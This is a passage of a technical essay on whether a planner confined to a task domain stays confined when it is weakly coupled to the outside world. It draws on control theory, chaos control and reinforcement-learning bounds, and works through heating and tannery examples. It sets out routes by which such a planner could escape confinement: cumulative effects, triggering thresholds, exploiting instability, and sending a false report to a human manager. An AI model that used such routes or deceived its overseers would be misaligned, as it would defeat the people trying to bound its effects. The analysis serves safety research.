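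In their example, someone has installed a small air conditioner between an upstairs room and the room below it to bring them to the same temperature, but has swapped the thermostats, so the device moves heat from the colder room to the warmer one. Its effect is half as strong as that of the ordinary leak between the other two rooms, which carries heat from warmer to colder. For this building, ε_c is √2/7, or about 0.2.

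Bousquet and Slotine simulated the building from random starting temperatures at three strengths of coupling. At half of ε_c, the building behaved as the approximation predicts: temperatures evened out within each storey, and then between storeys. At 2.5 times ε_c, it could settle into several different states, which the approximation does not predict. At five times ε_c, it was often unstable. Their guarantee ends at the critical value ε_c, but a building slightly above it may still work perfectly well.

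A simplified calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose every flow is exactly proportional to the temperature difference, and let k be the strength of the air conditioner relative to the ordinary leak, so that k is 0.5 in the example. The building is then unstable if

ε > (1 − k) / (2k)

For k = 0.5 this gives a threshold of 0.5, about two and a half times ε_c. Below the threshold, heat spreads through each storey fast enough for the ordinary leak to carry away more than the device pumps back. Above it, the device warms its own room faster than the heat can spread to the room with the leak, so the temperature difference across the device grows and the device pumps harder.

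If the air conditioner is stronger than the leak (k > 1), the threshold falls below zero and the building is unstable at every coupling above zero. At ε = 0 nothing passes between the storeys, because in this model ε scales the device as well as the leak. With k = 2, ε = 0.001, and a conductance of 1 per hour within each storey, any difference between the storeys doubles about every 690 hours until the device reaches its power limit. The building still goes through the Simon–Ando phases. Each storey first settles internally as if it were alone, and then the storeys move as aggregates, but they move apart. Bousquet and Slotine's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the storeys would settle with each other if one ignored the small differences within them.

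A weak coupling may therefore make an effect slow without making it small. In the passive building, the final effect was limited because heat could only even out. With an active device, the device's power supply sets that limit instead of the wall.

### Dynamics that nobody chooses

The air conditioner follows a fixed rule, and so does everything else in these models. The matrix A is given at the start and never changes. Bousquet and Slotine allow for an outside input that varies slowly and stays within bounds, but they take the input as given too. None of the models contains a planner that compares possible actions. Such a planner might heat the next room deliberately, and its best plan might change because a link exists.

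Once a planner's behaviour is known, one can still apply the theorems by treating the planner and its surroundings as a single system. But the coupling then depends on the planner as well as the wall. Suppose a controller reads a thermometer in room B and heats room A by an extra 0.5 degrees per hour for every degree that B falls below 18. When B is below 18, its temperature affects A with a coupling of 0.5 per hour, while the wall alone would give 0.001. An engineer who measured the wall before installing the controller would underestimate ε by a factor of 500. This strong link runs from B into A, so it doesn't break confinement, but a controller with a thermometer in A and a heater in B would create an equally strong link from A into B.

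The order of the quantifiers causes trouble again if people don't know the planner's behaviour in advance. The theorems take the dynamics as fixed and guarantee that some coupling is weak enough for them. With a planner, the coupling is usually there first, and the planner then chooses among many behaviours, each of which gives different dynamics. In the air conditioner example, the simplified building is stable at k = 0.5 for any coupling below 0.5, but the coupling has to be below about 0.056 at k = 0.9 and below about 0.005 at k = 0.99. For every k less than one, some nonzero coupling is weak enough, but no single nonzero coupling is weak enough for all of them. If a planner could set k for itself, showing that the building is stable would require a limit on how high it can set k, as well as knowing ε.

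## How far a planner can push through a weak link

Control theory, the branch of engineering about steering systems through their inputs, can show how much a planner gains by choosing when, how hard and how long to run its heater. A system is "controllable" if some input can bring it to any chosen state. Engineers separately measure how much input that takes, which they call "control energy".

### Whether an input exists, and what it costs

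Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, define both for systems like Ando and Simon's, with an input added:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t)

Here u(t) is the input at step t, and b lists the variables it acts on directly. The control energy, a measure of effort rather than physical energy in joules, is the sum of the squares of the inputs, u(0)² + u(1)² and so on. Because of the squares, a short burst takes far more control energy than the same total input spread over many steps.

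Suppose a planner can heat or cool room A, the wall between rooms A and B has a coupling of 0.001 per hour, and the building loses no heat outdoors. The planner's task is to make room B one degree warmer after two hours, with A back at its starting temperature. In principle, it can do this by heating A by 1,000 degrees in the first hour. In the second hour, one degree crosses the wall and the planner cools A by the remaining 999. Similar inputs can reach any other pair of temperatures, so the building is controllable, but this one takes about two million units of energy and no real heater could follow it. If the coupling were zero, no input could warm B.

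The controllability Gramian is a table from which one can work out the cost of every target. To build it, take the pattern of temperatures that one unit of heat leaves at the end of the period, once for each hour in which the planner might have added the heat. Then combine the patterns:

W = Σ (Aˢb)(Aˢb)ᵀ, for s from 0 to T − 1

Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems*, point out another way to interpret W. If the input were random noise with a variance of one, W would contain the variances and covariances of the final temperatures. Temperature patterns that noise produces easily therefore take little energy to produce on purpose.

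Each eigenvalue of W belongs to one such pattern, and the effort needed to produce one unit of the pattern is one divided by the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue therefore sets the worst-case effort. For the two rooms over two hours, the eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.0000005. The larger eigenvalue's pattern is almost entirely a warmer room A, which takes half a unit of effort. Warming room B while leaving A unchanged corresponds to the smaller eigenvalue and takes about two million units.

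These figures are much lower when the planner has more time. With 100 hours instead of two, it can reach the same target with about 13 units. It heats A for roughly the first half of the period, cools it for the rest, and never changes A's temperature by more than about 0.65 degrees in an hour. An ordinary heater and cooler could do this through the same wall. Lindmark and Altafini found a related effect in earlier simulations, where patterns that die away quickly took more energy to control than patterns that linger.

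The worst case may also be the wrong case for somebody who wants to know whether a planner is confined. Lindmark and Altafini prove that raising one chosen variable by one unit, and letting all the others end up wherever they may, costs one divided by that variable's own entry on the diagonal of W. If nothing depends on where room A ends up, one degree in B over 100 hours costs only 3.5 units. Turned round, their formula gives the most that a planner with an energy budget E can do to room B:

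largest rise in B = √(E × W_BB)

With a budget of one unit, the planner can shift the temperature by 0.001 degrees in two hours and by 0.53 degrees in 100 hours, just over the half-degree tolerance. A building can have some targets that need an impractically large budget and still have one that needs only a small budget and breaks the tolerance.

### Heat that escapes and salt that doesn't

So far room B has had nowhere to lose its heat. Suppose it loses heat outdoors at a rate of λ per hour. Let R_A and R_B be how far each room is above the temperature it would have had without the heater. Then

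dR_B/dt = ε(R_A − R_B) − λR_B

When B stops warming, the heat coming through the wall equals the heat going outdoors, and

R_B = ε/(ε + λ) × R_A

With ε at 0.001 and λ at 0.01 per hour, the fraction is one eleventh. A heater that can raise A by 5 degrees raises B by about 0.45 degrees, and B gets halfway there in 63 hours. B therefore never exceeds the half-degree tolerance. Running the heater in bursts doesn't help the planner, because B can never rise by more than one eleventh of the highest rise in A. Only a heater that could raise A by more than 5.5 degrees could push B past the tolerance.

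This result depends on how ε compares with λ. If a builder insulates B's outside wall so well that λ falls to 0.0001 per hour, the same heater eventually raises B by about 4.5 degrees, even though the wall between the rooms hasn't changed. An inspector who measured only that wall would find the same weak coupling with or without the insulation and miss the tenfold difference in the heater's effect on B.

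Some outside quantities do not decay at all. Suppose a planner runs a tannery that uses 50 kilograms of salt a day, and one gram in every kilogram washes into a pond with no outlet. Here ε is 0.001 kilograms reaching the pond per kilogram used, and the effect is simply

ε × size of the action × time

The pond gains 50 grams of salt a day, or about 18 kilograms in a year and 180 in ten years. If the owner can accept 10 kilograms, the tannery stays within that limit for 200 days. A link ten times weaker would extend this to 2,000 days, but the salt would still pass the limit after that. If a stream carried away one per cent of the salt each day, the amount would level off at 5 kilograms and never reach the limit.

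So a planner with constant, modest leverage can be confined permanently with respect to one outside variable and only temporarily with respect to another, even if its links to both are equally strong. A claim that a planner is confined has to cover the slowest-decaying variable that anyone outside cares about, which is often a stock, such as a pollutant or a debt.

### Controllable only on paper

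These sums don't show that a planner can use every nonzero link, though a standard concept in control theory, structural controllability, can suggest otherwise. A system is structurally controllable if some input could control it for almost any choice of link strengths, so the test depends only on which variables influence which. A link with a strength of one in a billion counts as much as a link with a strength of one. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that if every variable can influence every other by some route, and each also depends on its own previous value, an input to any single variable can control the whole network for almost any choice of link strengths.

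They also show that controllability may mean little in practice. Their example is a one-way chain in which each variable takes half the previous value of the one before it, and the input acts only on the first. With ten variables, the chain is fully controllable in ten steps. But an input of 1 is halved nine times on its way to the last variable, which receives only 1/512. Setting that variable to 1 therefore takes an input of 512, and the energy is the square of the input, or 262,144 units. Every link in this chain is strong compared with the insulated wall. If each link passed on a thousandth instead of a half, a chain of only three variables would need an input of a million.

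Waiting longer than ten steps doesn't reduce the input needed in this chain. Each variable keeps none of its previous value, so an earlier input has already left the end of the chain and can't add to a later one. The rooms store heat, so earlier inputs there could add to later ones.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, looked for the same problem in randomly generated networks. They found the smallest set of inputs that structural theory requires for full control, then calculated whether those inputs could bring the network acceptably close to a target, given the limited precision of a computer. Most of the networks that counted as most controllable in theory, because they needed very few inputs, were uncontrollable in practice. Among random networks of 100 nodes with an average of four links per node, only about one in ten passed at the worst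 setting. With six or eight links per node, almost none did.

Chen and colleagues argue that fewer inputs mean longer chains from each input to the variables it has to move, and that the energy needed grows exponentially with the length of a chain. More precise arithmetic fixed only a few of the failed networks, while adding a few inputs in well-chosen places greatly reduced the energy. Their paper is a preprint, but Lindmark and Altafini also conclude that a structurally controllable network often can't be controlled in practice.

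*Sharp Observability Costs for Strongly Coupled Parabolic Systems with Vanishing Principal Coupling* (Zhu, 2026) proves how the input a controller needs depends on ε. In these systems, several quantities spread through a region as heat does, and ε sets how strongly they influence one another. The controller acts on some of the quantities and has to bring all of them to zero by a fixed time. With two quantities and an input to one, the peak input needed in the worst case grows as 1/|ε|. If the influence must pass through q couplings in succession, the peak input grows as 1/|ε|^q, and at ε = 0 no input is sufficient.

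Zhu proves upper and lower bounds that both grow at this rate, so a better schedule can't avoid it. The two-hour recipe for the rooms follows the same rule, peaking at 1,000 degrees when ε is 0.001. The theorem gives the growth rate for a fixed deadline, but not the input needed for a particular wall. A planner that can wait may do much better, as the 100-hour recipe did.

A planner may also do better if it can act in several places. Pasqualetti and colleagues study networks of weakly coupled clusters, with an input at every variable that links to another cluster. Each cluster's controller cancels the influence of neighbouring clusters, then steers its own cluster as if it were alone. The energy this takes depends on the clusters and the strength of the coupling between them, and need not grow with the size of the whole network. Weaker coupling reduces the energy needed because there is less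 influence to cancel. So although Simon's building would be hard to control from one room, it would be easy to control with a heater in every room. Many copies of a planner acting together might have this kind of distributed control.

A planner can therefore use a nonzero link to produce a particular effect outside its task domain only if it has enough input, time and access. In the building with the outdoor leak, the heater can affect room B, but only by 0.45 degrees.

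### Effects larger than the push

The heat that warmed room B in these examples came from the planner's own heater. But if something outside has its own supply of energy, a small push may release it, and then the effort the push takes doesn't indicate how large the effect will be.

A threshold is the simplest case. Suppose room B is at 20 degrees and has a 3,000-watt cooling unit that switches on at 20.4. The planner in A can raise B by at most 0.45 degrees, just enough to switch the unit on. If it takes 1,000 watt-hours to warm B by one degree, as before, only about 4.5 watts are crossing the wall when B's temperature settles, yet 3,000 watts of cooling start. If the owner had set the thermostat to 20.5 degrees, the planner could not have triggered the unit. The strength of the link affects only whether B reaches the threshold, and the cooling unit determines the effect after that.

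Timing also matters if the outside system is already approaching a threshold. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point* (2014) considers a noisy system whose conditions slowly change until its present state disappears and it has to move to one of several others. When the noise is low, a single brief push about as large as the noise can influence which state it ends up in. A push at the wrong moment might have no lasting effect.

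Unstable dynamics amplify small pushes without a sharp threshold. If a disturbance outside the task domain grows at rate g, a push of size p becomes p × exp(gt) after time t, until something stops the growth. A link ten times weaker makes p ten times smaller, but this only delays the same effect by 2.3/g. If g is 0.1 per hour, the delay is 23 hours.

Physicists have used such growth to steer chaotic systems, in which trajectories that start very close together separate exponentially. In *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990), Troy Shinbrot and co-authors used this sensitivity to bring a chaotic system to a desired state quickly by making a small, well-chosen change to one of its parameters. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first experimental demonstration in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992).

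A made-up example shows why a small push is enough. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step, and subtract 1 whenever the result reaches 1 or more. Suppose a controller can change the starting number by at most 0.001 in either direction, so the possible starting numbers cover a range 0.002 wide. After nine doublings, this range grows to 1.024, which is wider than the whole interval, so for any target there is an allowed push that hits it at the ninth step. Without a push, the sequence would come within 0.001 of a given target about once in 500 steps. Halving the largest allowed push would add one step.

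Macau and Grebogi (2008), in *Controlling Chaos*, describe a method for systems with more variables. They start with a short line of states that tiny adjustments could reach. Using a model, they follow this line forwards in time and the target region backwards until the two meet. Tracing the meeting point back to the original line shows which adjustment to make. The average travel time grows with the logarithm of one over the size of the target, so a much smaller target takes only a little longer to reach.

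NASA has used this kind of sensitivity outside the laboratory. According to *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000), NASA steered the ISEE-3 spacecraft towards a comet with small corrections that took little fuel, relying mostly on the gravity of larger bodies. Few cases could be more favourable, since engineers know the equations of gravity very well and can track a spacecraft accurately.

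A small push must be accurate to reach its target. In the doubling example, to land within 0.001 of the target, the controller must know the starting number and place its push to within about two millionths. A model that is wrong by 0.001 at each step may miss by half the interval after nine steps. Errors grow by the same factor as the push, which is why Macau and Grebogi say that finite measurements rule out long-range prediction of a chaotic system.

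A controller can relax this requirement by repeatedly measuring and correcting, since small errors are easy to cancel. Shinbrot and his co-authors reported that their method still worked with a little noise or a slightly wrong model. A controller does not always need equations either. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) describes methods that first try out small changes and learn from recorded data how the system responds. Experimenters have used such methods on lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. The control of patterns that extend through space was still an open question in 2000.

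A planner behind a weak link may find such corrections hard to make, because the link that weakens its influence may also weaken what it can observe. Zhu mainly studies how well one can infer all the quantities in a system by measuring a few. In the worst case, a measurement error can become about 1/|ε| times as large in the inferred values, growing at the same rate as the peak input. A good thermometer in room B would remove the difficulty, but it would also be a new link.

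Steering a chaotic system can also only reach states that the system could visit anyway, which is why the 1990 paper uses the word "accessible". A planner that could steer the weather might choose where a storm went, but it couldn't produce temperatures that never occur in the climate. If people outside can accept every state in the system's normal range, steering within that range does not break the tolerance. Most systems give a planner less leverage than this. Boccaletti and colleagues note that where the dynamics are not chaotic, the pushes must generally be about as large as the motion they are meant to change.

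Chaos also complicates the choice of tolerance. If the weather is sensitive enough, running a heater or opening a window today changes which days are wet next month. A tolerance on the exact state of a chaotic system would therefore rule out every planner and every household appliance. Anyone claiming that a planner is confined has to specify something more useful, such as how much it may change average rainfall or whether it may be able to choose which days are wet. An appliance that disturbs the weather can't choose the outcome, and neither can a planner with a poor model.

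People can amplify a planner's effects as well. Suppose the heating controller in A sends a daily report to a building manager, who sets the heating in every room. If the controller falsely reported that B's thermometer reads five degrees too high, the manager might turn B up by five degrees. Writing the false report takes almost no power. The heat comes from the boiler, on the manager's authority, so neither the conductance of the wall nor the size of the controller's heater limits the effect.

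But a manager is much less predictable than a thermostat. The manager might walk into room B, notice that it is warm enough, and have the controller repaired. To rely on the manager, the controller would need a fairly accurate model of what the manager believes and checks, much as steering a chaotic system requires a fairly accurate model of its dynamics. The manager's powers also limit what the controller can achieve, since a report to somebody who controls only the lights will not warm room B. A bound on the planner's influence through its links must therefore include the most that each device or person it can trigger would add.

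## How a small coupling changes the best plan

The case for confinement also depends on how much a planner gains by using a link between two parts of the world. If the parts are weakly coupled, one might expect the best plan for the whole to be roughly the best plans for the parts, carried out side by side. A planner would then lose almost nothing by ignoring the links.

Control theorists can check this with the "optimal value function", which gives, for every state of a system, the highest total reward or lowest total cost that any plan can achieve from there on. The plan is usually "feedback", a rule that sets the inputs from the current state, as a thermostat does. Given the optimal value function, one can find the best feedback by choosing at each moment the input with the best combination of immediate result and later value.

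### Two rooms and two devices

Suppose rooms A and B each have a device that can heat or cool, and one controller runs both. Let x_A and x_B be how many degrees each room is from its target, and u_A and u_B how fast the devices change the temperatures, in degrees per hour. The controller sets u_A and u_B to minimize the total of x_A² + x_B² + u_A² + u_B² over time, measured in hours.

If the wall insulated perfectly, the best feedback would be u_A = −x_A and u_B = −x_B, and the optimal value function would be x_A² + x_B². This is a sum with one term per room, so the controller could plan for each room without looking at the other. With a coupling of 0.01 per hour, the solution becomes

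V ≈ 0.99x_A² + 0.99x_B² + 0.02x_A x_B

u_A ≈ −0.99x_A − 0.01x_B

and u_B has the same form. The mixed term appears because each room's heat now affects the other. But it is small, and a controller that kept the two separate rules would pay at most about 0.02 per cent more than the best possible cost. In this building the natural expectation is correct.

### When the separate plans are fragile

Koltai and Junge (2012), in *Optimal value functions for weakly coupled systems*, investigated when the expectation fails. Their systems consist of parts that each have their own inputs and costs. They call the rule that simply combines the best feedback for each isolated part the "naive feedback". Their coupling constant compares influence between parts with influence within them:

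ε_f = the largest value of ‖∂f_i/∂x_j‖ / ‖∂f_i/∂x_i‖ over all pairs of different parts i and j

Here f_i is the rate of change of part i, and x_j is the list of variables of part j. The constant has no units. A system is weakly coupled if the constant is far below one.

Most of the paper is about linear systems with quadratic costs, like the two rooms. The optimal value function is then xᵀPx, where P is a table of numbers whose off-diagonal blocks hold the mixed terms. Let Δ be the table of links that somebody adds to an uncoupled system, and δP the change in P that results. Koltai and Junge use the bound

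‖δP‖ / ‖P‖ ≤ 2‖Δ‖ / s + terms of order ‖Δ‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The number s, called the separation, depends on how the uncoupled parts behave under the naive feedback, and it is small if they are easily thrown off balance. For the two rooms s is 2 and ‖Δ‖ is 0.02, so the leading term allows P to change by 2 per cent. It actually changes by 1.4 per cent.

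Koltai and Junge show that the separation s is at most twice the "stability radius" r, the size of the smallest change to the system that would stop it from settling under the naive feedback. They also show that if r is large compared with the system's own rates, a small coupling changes the value function only a little, at least to leading order. But if the coupling is strong enough to destabilize the system, ‖Δ‖ is at least r, and the leading term of the bound is at least one, which allows a change as large as the original value function. A device like the miswired air conditioner can destabilize two rooms, but a passive wall can't.

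One of Koltai and Junge's examples shows how much a weak coupling can change the best plan. The first part of the system has two variables, p and q, and the second has one, w. The controller can push p and w directly, but not q. A disturbance in q fades on its own, but until then it feeds into p at a rate of 1,000 and causes very high costs. They then add two weak links, from w to q at a rate of −0.1 and from p to w at 0.04. By their definition, the coupling constant is 0.04.

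Under the naive feedback, the coupled system no longer settles, so the total cost grows without limit. The best plan for the coupled system, however, has a lower cost than the best plan without the links. The cost of a one-unit disturbance in q falls from about 93,000 to about 33,000, because the controller can now act on q through w, over a link with a strength of 0.1. The push on w doesn't depend on q in the naive feedback, but the best plan applies a push of about 450 on w for each unit of q, nearly four times the push on p.

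Koltai and Junge write in their abstract that the value function "might change drastically" if a weak coupling can destabilize the system, and in their introduction that it "differs massively". The bound supports only the first claim, since an upper limit of one or more doesn't force the change to be large. In the example with p, q and w, the leading term would allow a change more than 5,000 times the size of P, but the actual change is about two thirds of P. The bound also allows large changes from couplings far smaller than the stability radius, though Koltai and Junge report finding no examples of this. The argument is even weaker for systems with many parts. If there are k parts and the coupling is measured by its largest single block, a destabilizing coupling guarantees only that the leading term is at least 1/(k − 1).

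For linear systems, a short calculation shows that at least the plan has to change. Let K₀x be the naive push in state x, Kx the best push in the coupled system, and V the coupled system's optimal value function. If the cost of a push is its square, then under the naive feedback

dV/dt = ‖(K − K₀)x‖² − ‖K₀x‖² − (the cost per unit of time of being in state x)

If the right-hand side were negative in every state except the target, V would keep falling and the system would settle. So if the system doesn't settle under the naive feedback, then in some state the best push must differ from the naive push by at least the size of the naive push. This doesn't show that the value function changes much overall.

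Even when coupling changes the value function a lot, the result may still be close to a sum of separate functions, one for each subsystem. Koltai and Junge computed the value function for a simplified nonlinear model of two connected reactors, with a coupling constant of about 0.1 that they chose to destabilize the naive feedback. The coupling changed the value function by more than 100 per cent on one measure and more than 80 per cent on another. But the best approximation by a sum of two functions, one for each reactor, differed from the true value function by only 16 per cent. One could still plan for these reactors almost separately, though not with the value functions that ignore the coupling.

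In all these examples, one controller sets the inputs of every part, and its objective covers every part. When it pushes w to deal with q, it is using an input its designers gave it on a variable it is supposed to manage. The example shows that coordinating across a weak link can be valuable, but not that a planner restricted to the first part would try to influence the second. Such a planner couldn't push w directly and would have to act on it through the link from p, which has strength 0.04. Whether that would be worth the effort needs a separate calculation.

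### How the horizon enters

Koltai and Junge add up costs over unlimited time. A result from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act from rewards, helps show how the length of the planner's horizon matters. Researchers in this field often describe the world as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain where the probabilities of the next state also depend on an action and each step gives a reward.

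Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, asked how accurate a learner's model of its environment must be. The "simulation lemma" they proved guarantees that if the model's probabilities and rewards are close enough to the true ones, any fixed rule for choosing actions earns nearly the same in the model as in reality. For average rewards, the rule must also approach its long-run average within the horizon. Their version requires very high accuracy, because the permitted error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square of the horizon. Later versions give tighter bounds, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the best possible constants.

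In their version, ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. Suppose a model leaves out a link through which the world slips into a different state once in 20,000 steps. It gives one outcome 0.00005 too much probability and another 0.00005 too little, so ε is 0.0001 per step. If the model has the rewards right and each step pays between 0 and 1, then over H steps

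error in the expected total ≤ ε × H(H − 1) / 4

The error bound grows with the square of the horizon H because a slip can affect every later reward, and the chance that one has happened increases with each step. The largest possible total reward is H, so the bound as a share of that maximum grows only in proportion to ε × H. The table shows this bound for ε = 0.0001, alongside the tight bound of Lobel and Parr.

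| Horizon (steps) | Simple bound on the error | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00225 | 0.00225 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.2475 | 0.2471 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 24.98 | 24.56 | 2.5% |

Over 100,000 steps, the simple bound is about 250,000, which exceeds the maximum possible reward of 100,000. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof keeps counting additional misplaced probability after all of it has been misplaced. Their own bound is about 80,000.

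These are worst cases. To show that their bound can't be improved, Lobel and Parr use a world with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. The model omits a small chance of moving permanently from the first state to the second. If the world could return to the first state with a probability of 0.1 per step, omitting the same link would cause an error of only about 0.5 over 1,000 steps, instead of 24.56. The effect of a link on long plans therefore depends heavily on whether the change it causes can be reversed.

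The lemma also limits how much a planner can gain from a link. Lobel and Parr show that the best plan in a wrong model, when carried out in reality, scores at most twice the error bound below the best real plan. If the wrong model is the one without the link, taking the link into account can improve the planner's score by at most that amount. When ε is 0.0001, this is 0.0045 over ten steps and about 49 over 1,000 steps. The limit holds only if ε covers every state and every action, including any that opens a door.

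A plan can score only slightly better than another and still be very different from it. Kearns and Singh describe a state that gives no reward but leads, with a small probability at each step, to a state that gives a high reward forever. Suppose the probability is 0.0001 and the good state gives 1 per step, and that a planner can either wait to reach it or take a steady 0.5 per step somewhere else. Taking the steady reward is better for horizons up to about 16,000 steps, and waiting is better for longer ones. Near that horizon, the two plans score almost the same, but the planner spends its time in entirely different states. If the good state is outside the task domain, a longer horizon alone can give the planner an incentive to leave, and training methods that shorten the horizon can remove that incentive.

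### Influence that fades with distance

Other reinforcement learning results are more favourable to confinement. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks of agents, such as traffic signals, where each agent has its own state, actions and reward. An agent's next state depends only on its own action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. Each agent also follows a "localized" policy, which chooses actions based only on the agent's own state.

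Rewards count for less the later they come. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below one. Qu and colleagues consider the Q-function, which gives an agent's expected discounted reward from a given starting state and first action of the whole network. Suppose somebody changes the starting states and first actions of every agent more than κ links away. If no reward exceeds r̄, they prove that this changes the agent's Q-function by at most

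r̄ / (1 − γ) × γ^(κ+1)

Influence travels at most one link per step, so the change can't affect the agent's rewards until κ + 1 steps have passed, and by then those rewards are discounted. If the change is more than 50 links away and γ is 0.9, its effect is at most about 0.5 per cent of the largest possible total. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 60 per cent, which rules out very little.

The bound in this argument comes from the discounting and the limited speed of influence, so it doesn't require the links to be weak. It would be the same even if an agent copied its neighbour's state exactly at every step. For the same reason, it gives hardly any protection to an immediate neighbour, however weak the link.

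Qu and colleagues obtain a faster decay if the distribution of each agent's own state and action approaches its long-run form at a rate μᵗ, whatever the starting state and the policies. The factor γ in the power then becomes γμ. With γ at 0.99 and μ at 0.9, this factor is 0.891, and its 51st power is about 0.003, compared with 0.6 for γ alone. According to *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020), it is unclear whether influence fades in general without discounting, but the paper proves that it does if the interactions between agents are suitably bounded, a condition that, unlike the earlier one, is about weak coupling.

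The bound applies in both directions. An agent has little to gain from a change in a distant agent's starting state, and its own first action has little effect on the distant agent's discounted reward. But people outside a task domain may not discount the future as the planner does. The tannery's salt takes 200 days to pass the pond owner's limit, and discounting at γ = 0.9 per day would give almost no weight to what happens then.

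The result also assumes that the policies are local and given in advance. Qu and colleagues note that it concerns Q-functions, whereas some related work concerns optimal solutions. Their model does not cover an agent that can read the states of the whole network or send a message directly to a distant part of it. A planner connected to the internet may be one link away from almost every other agent.

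Similar results hold for the best plan itself in linear systems with quadratic costs. *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems* (2022) proves, without needing discounting, that the best feedback at one point of a network depends exponentially less on the state of points further away. Zhang, Li and Li (2022), in *On the Optimal Control of Network LQR with Spatially-Exponential Decaying Structure*, reach nearly the same conclusion for systems where influence decays with distance. They also show that controllers using only nearby information can perform almost as well as the best one. The rate of decay in their result depends on how stable the system is, and for an unstable system they must also assume that suitable feedback can stabilize it. This fits with the importance of the stability radius in Koltai and Junge's work.

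Even a plan that depends only on nearby states covers several parts together. *Separable approximations of optimal value functions under a decaying sensitivity assumption* (Sperl, Saluzzi and colleagues, 2023) approximates the optimal value function by a sum whose terms each cover a whole neighbourhood of the network. Adding up the value functions of single parts would leave out the mixed terms between neighbours, which may be the largest mixed terms.

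### A local model with a summary of the outside

Qu and colleagues bound the effect of an agent ignoring distant parts of the world. An agent may do better by keeping a short summary of how the outside affects it, an approach called "influence-based abstraction". The agent reasons in detail only about a few local variables and uses a prediction of the outside influences on them.

*Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) gives the example of a rover that explores a planet, sometimes using routes sent by a satellite. The satellite's decisions may depend on its battery and many other things, but the rover needs to predict only whether a route will be available at the next step. In this example, it can do so from the record of past availability. If the predicted probabilities are exactly right, the best plan in the rover's small model is also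 the best plan in the full world, given how the satellite behaves.

When the prediction is only approximate, Congeduti and colleagues prove that

loss in the planner's expected total ≤ 2h² × R × (largest error in the predicted influence)

Here h is the horizon in steps and R is the largest reward or penalty for one step. The error is again a sum of absolute differences between probabilities. If R is 1 and the error is 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.02 over ten steps and 200 over 1,000 steps. The bound grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma.

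The bound requires the other agents' policies to be fixed, although a fixed policy may include a rule for learning. The local model must contain every variable that directly affects the planner's reward or observations, and the planner must be able to observe all of these variables. The error in the bound must be the largest over all times and all local histories used for prediction. Congeduti and colleagues say the bound is impractical to compute for large problems, because the number of these histories may grow exponentially with time. In experiments with the rover, a small traffic network and a team of firefighters, they used average prediction errors instead, and found that lower errors went with better plans.

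The bound does not require weak coupling, so the satellite may affect the rover strongly, provided the rover predicts it well. The bound therefore supports planning with a local model, but it applies only to the planner's own score and does not limit the planner's effects on the outside.

A planner with a local model can even make use of the world outside that model. In the traffic experiment, the planner controls the lights at one of four intersections and tries to keep the number of waiting cars there low. Cars that leave its intersection sometimes come back by another road, after influencing the other lights on the way, so an accurate prediction of incoming traffic has to account for the cars the planner recently let through. If holding some cars back would reduce the later inflow enough, the best plan in the local model would do so, even though the model has no variable for any other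 intersection.

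## When stronger optimization makes a weak link worth using

A traffic planner might improve its score by holding cars back, but it would do better to adjust the timing of its own lights if that improved the score faster. A link to the outside becomes worth using when the gain justifies the effort and is larger per unit of effort than the best improvement still available inside the domain. A planner that finds the large inside improvements first will have only small ones left, so the harder it works, the more likely it is to reach a point where using the link improves its score more for the same effort.

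### The break-even point

Suppose the heating controller earns points for keeping room A comfortable, and that e hours of computing spent on better schedules for A's heater bring it

inside gain = 100 × (1 − exp(−e/10))

The first hour of computing earns about 9.5 points, and no amount earns more than 100. The controller can instead spend its hours finding ways to keep room B warm, which reduces A's heat loss. In this model, each of these hours warms B by a further ε degrees, and each degree is worth 5 points, so the outside return is 5ε points per hour.

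After e hours of work on A, one more hour there earns about 10 × exp(−e/10) points. The controller turns to B when this falls to 5ε, which happens at

e = 10 × ln(2/ε)

With ε at 0.01, that is about 53 hours, by which time the controller has earned 99.5 of the 100 points available inside. With ε at 0.001, it is about 76 hours, so making the link ten times weaker adds only 23 hours.

The logarithm comes from assuming that inside returns fall exponentially, and other assumptions give very different switching times. If the inside gain were 100 × e/(e + 10), it would also start at 10 points per hour and level off at 100, but the controller would turn to B after 131 hours with the stronger link and 437 with the weaker one. If work on A earned exactly 10 points per hour until the gain reached 100 and nothing after that, the controller would turn to B after ten hours at any ε above zero.

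So far computing has carried no penalty. If each hour subtracts 0.1 points, the controller stops after about 46 hours and never works on B, because the link with ε at 0.01 returns at most 0.05 points per hour. At this penalty, a link is worth using only if ε is above 0.02, however many hours the controller has. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 points per hour makes the link with ε at 0.01 worth using, but not the one at 0.001. With no penalty but only 50 hours of computing, the controller would use neither link.

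After the controller turns to B, it takes time to exceed the half-degree tolerance. Warming B by half a degree takes 50 hours at the stronger link and 500 at the weaker one, so with free computing the controller exceeds the tolerance after a total of 103 hours at the stronger link and 576 at the weaker one. In this model, weakening the link hardly delays the incentive to use it, but slows the resulting damage in proportion.

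A planner with a lot of effort available may spend most of it on a weak link. With 1,000 free hours and ε at 0.01, the controller spends 947 hours on B, even though B contributes only about a third of its total score.

### A tiny advantage and a large disruption

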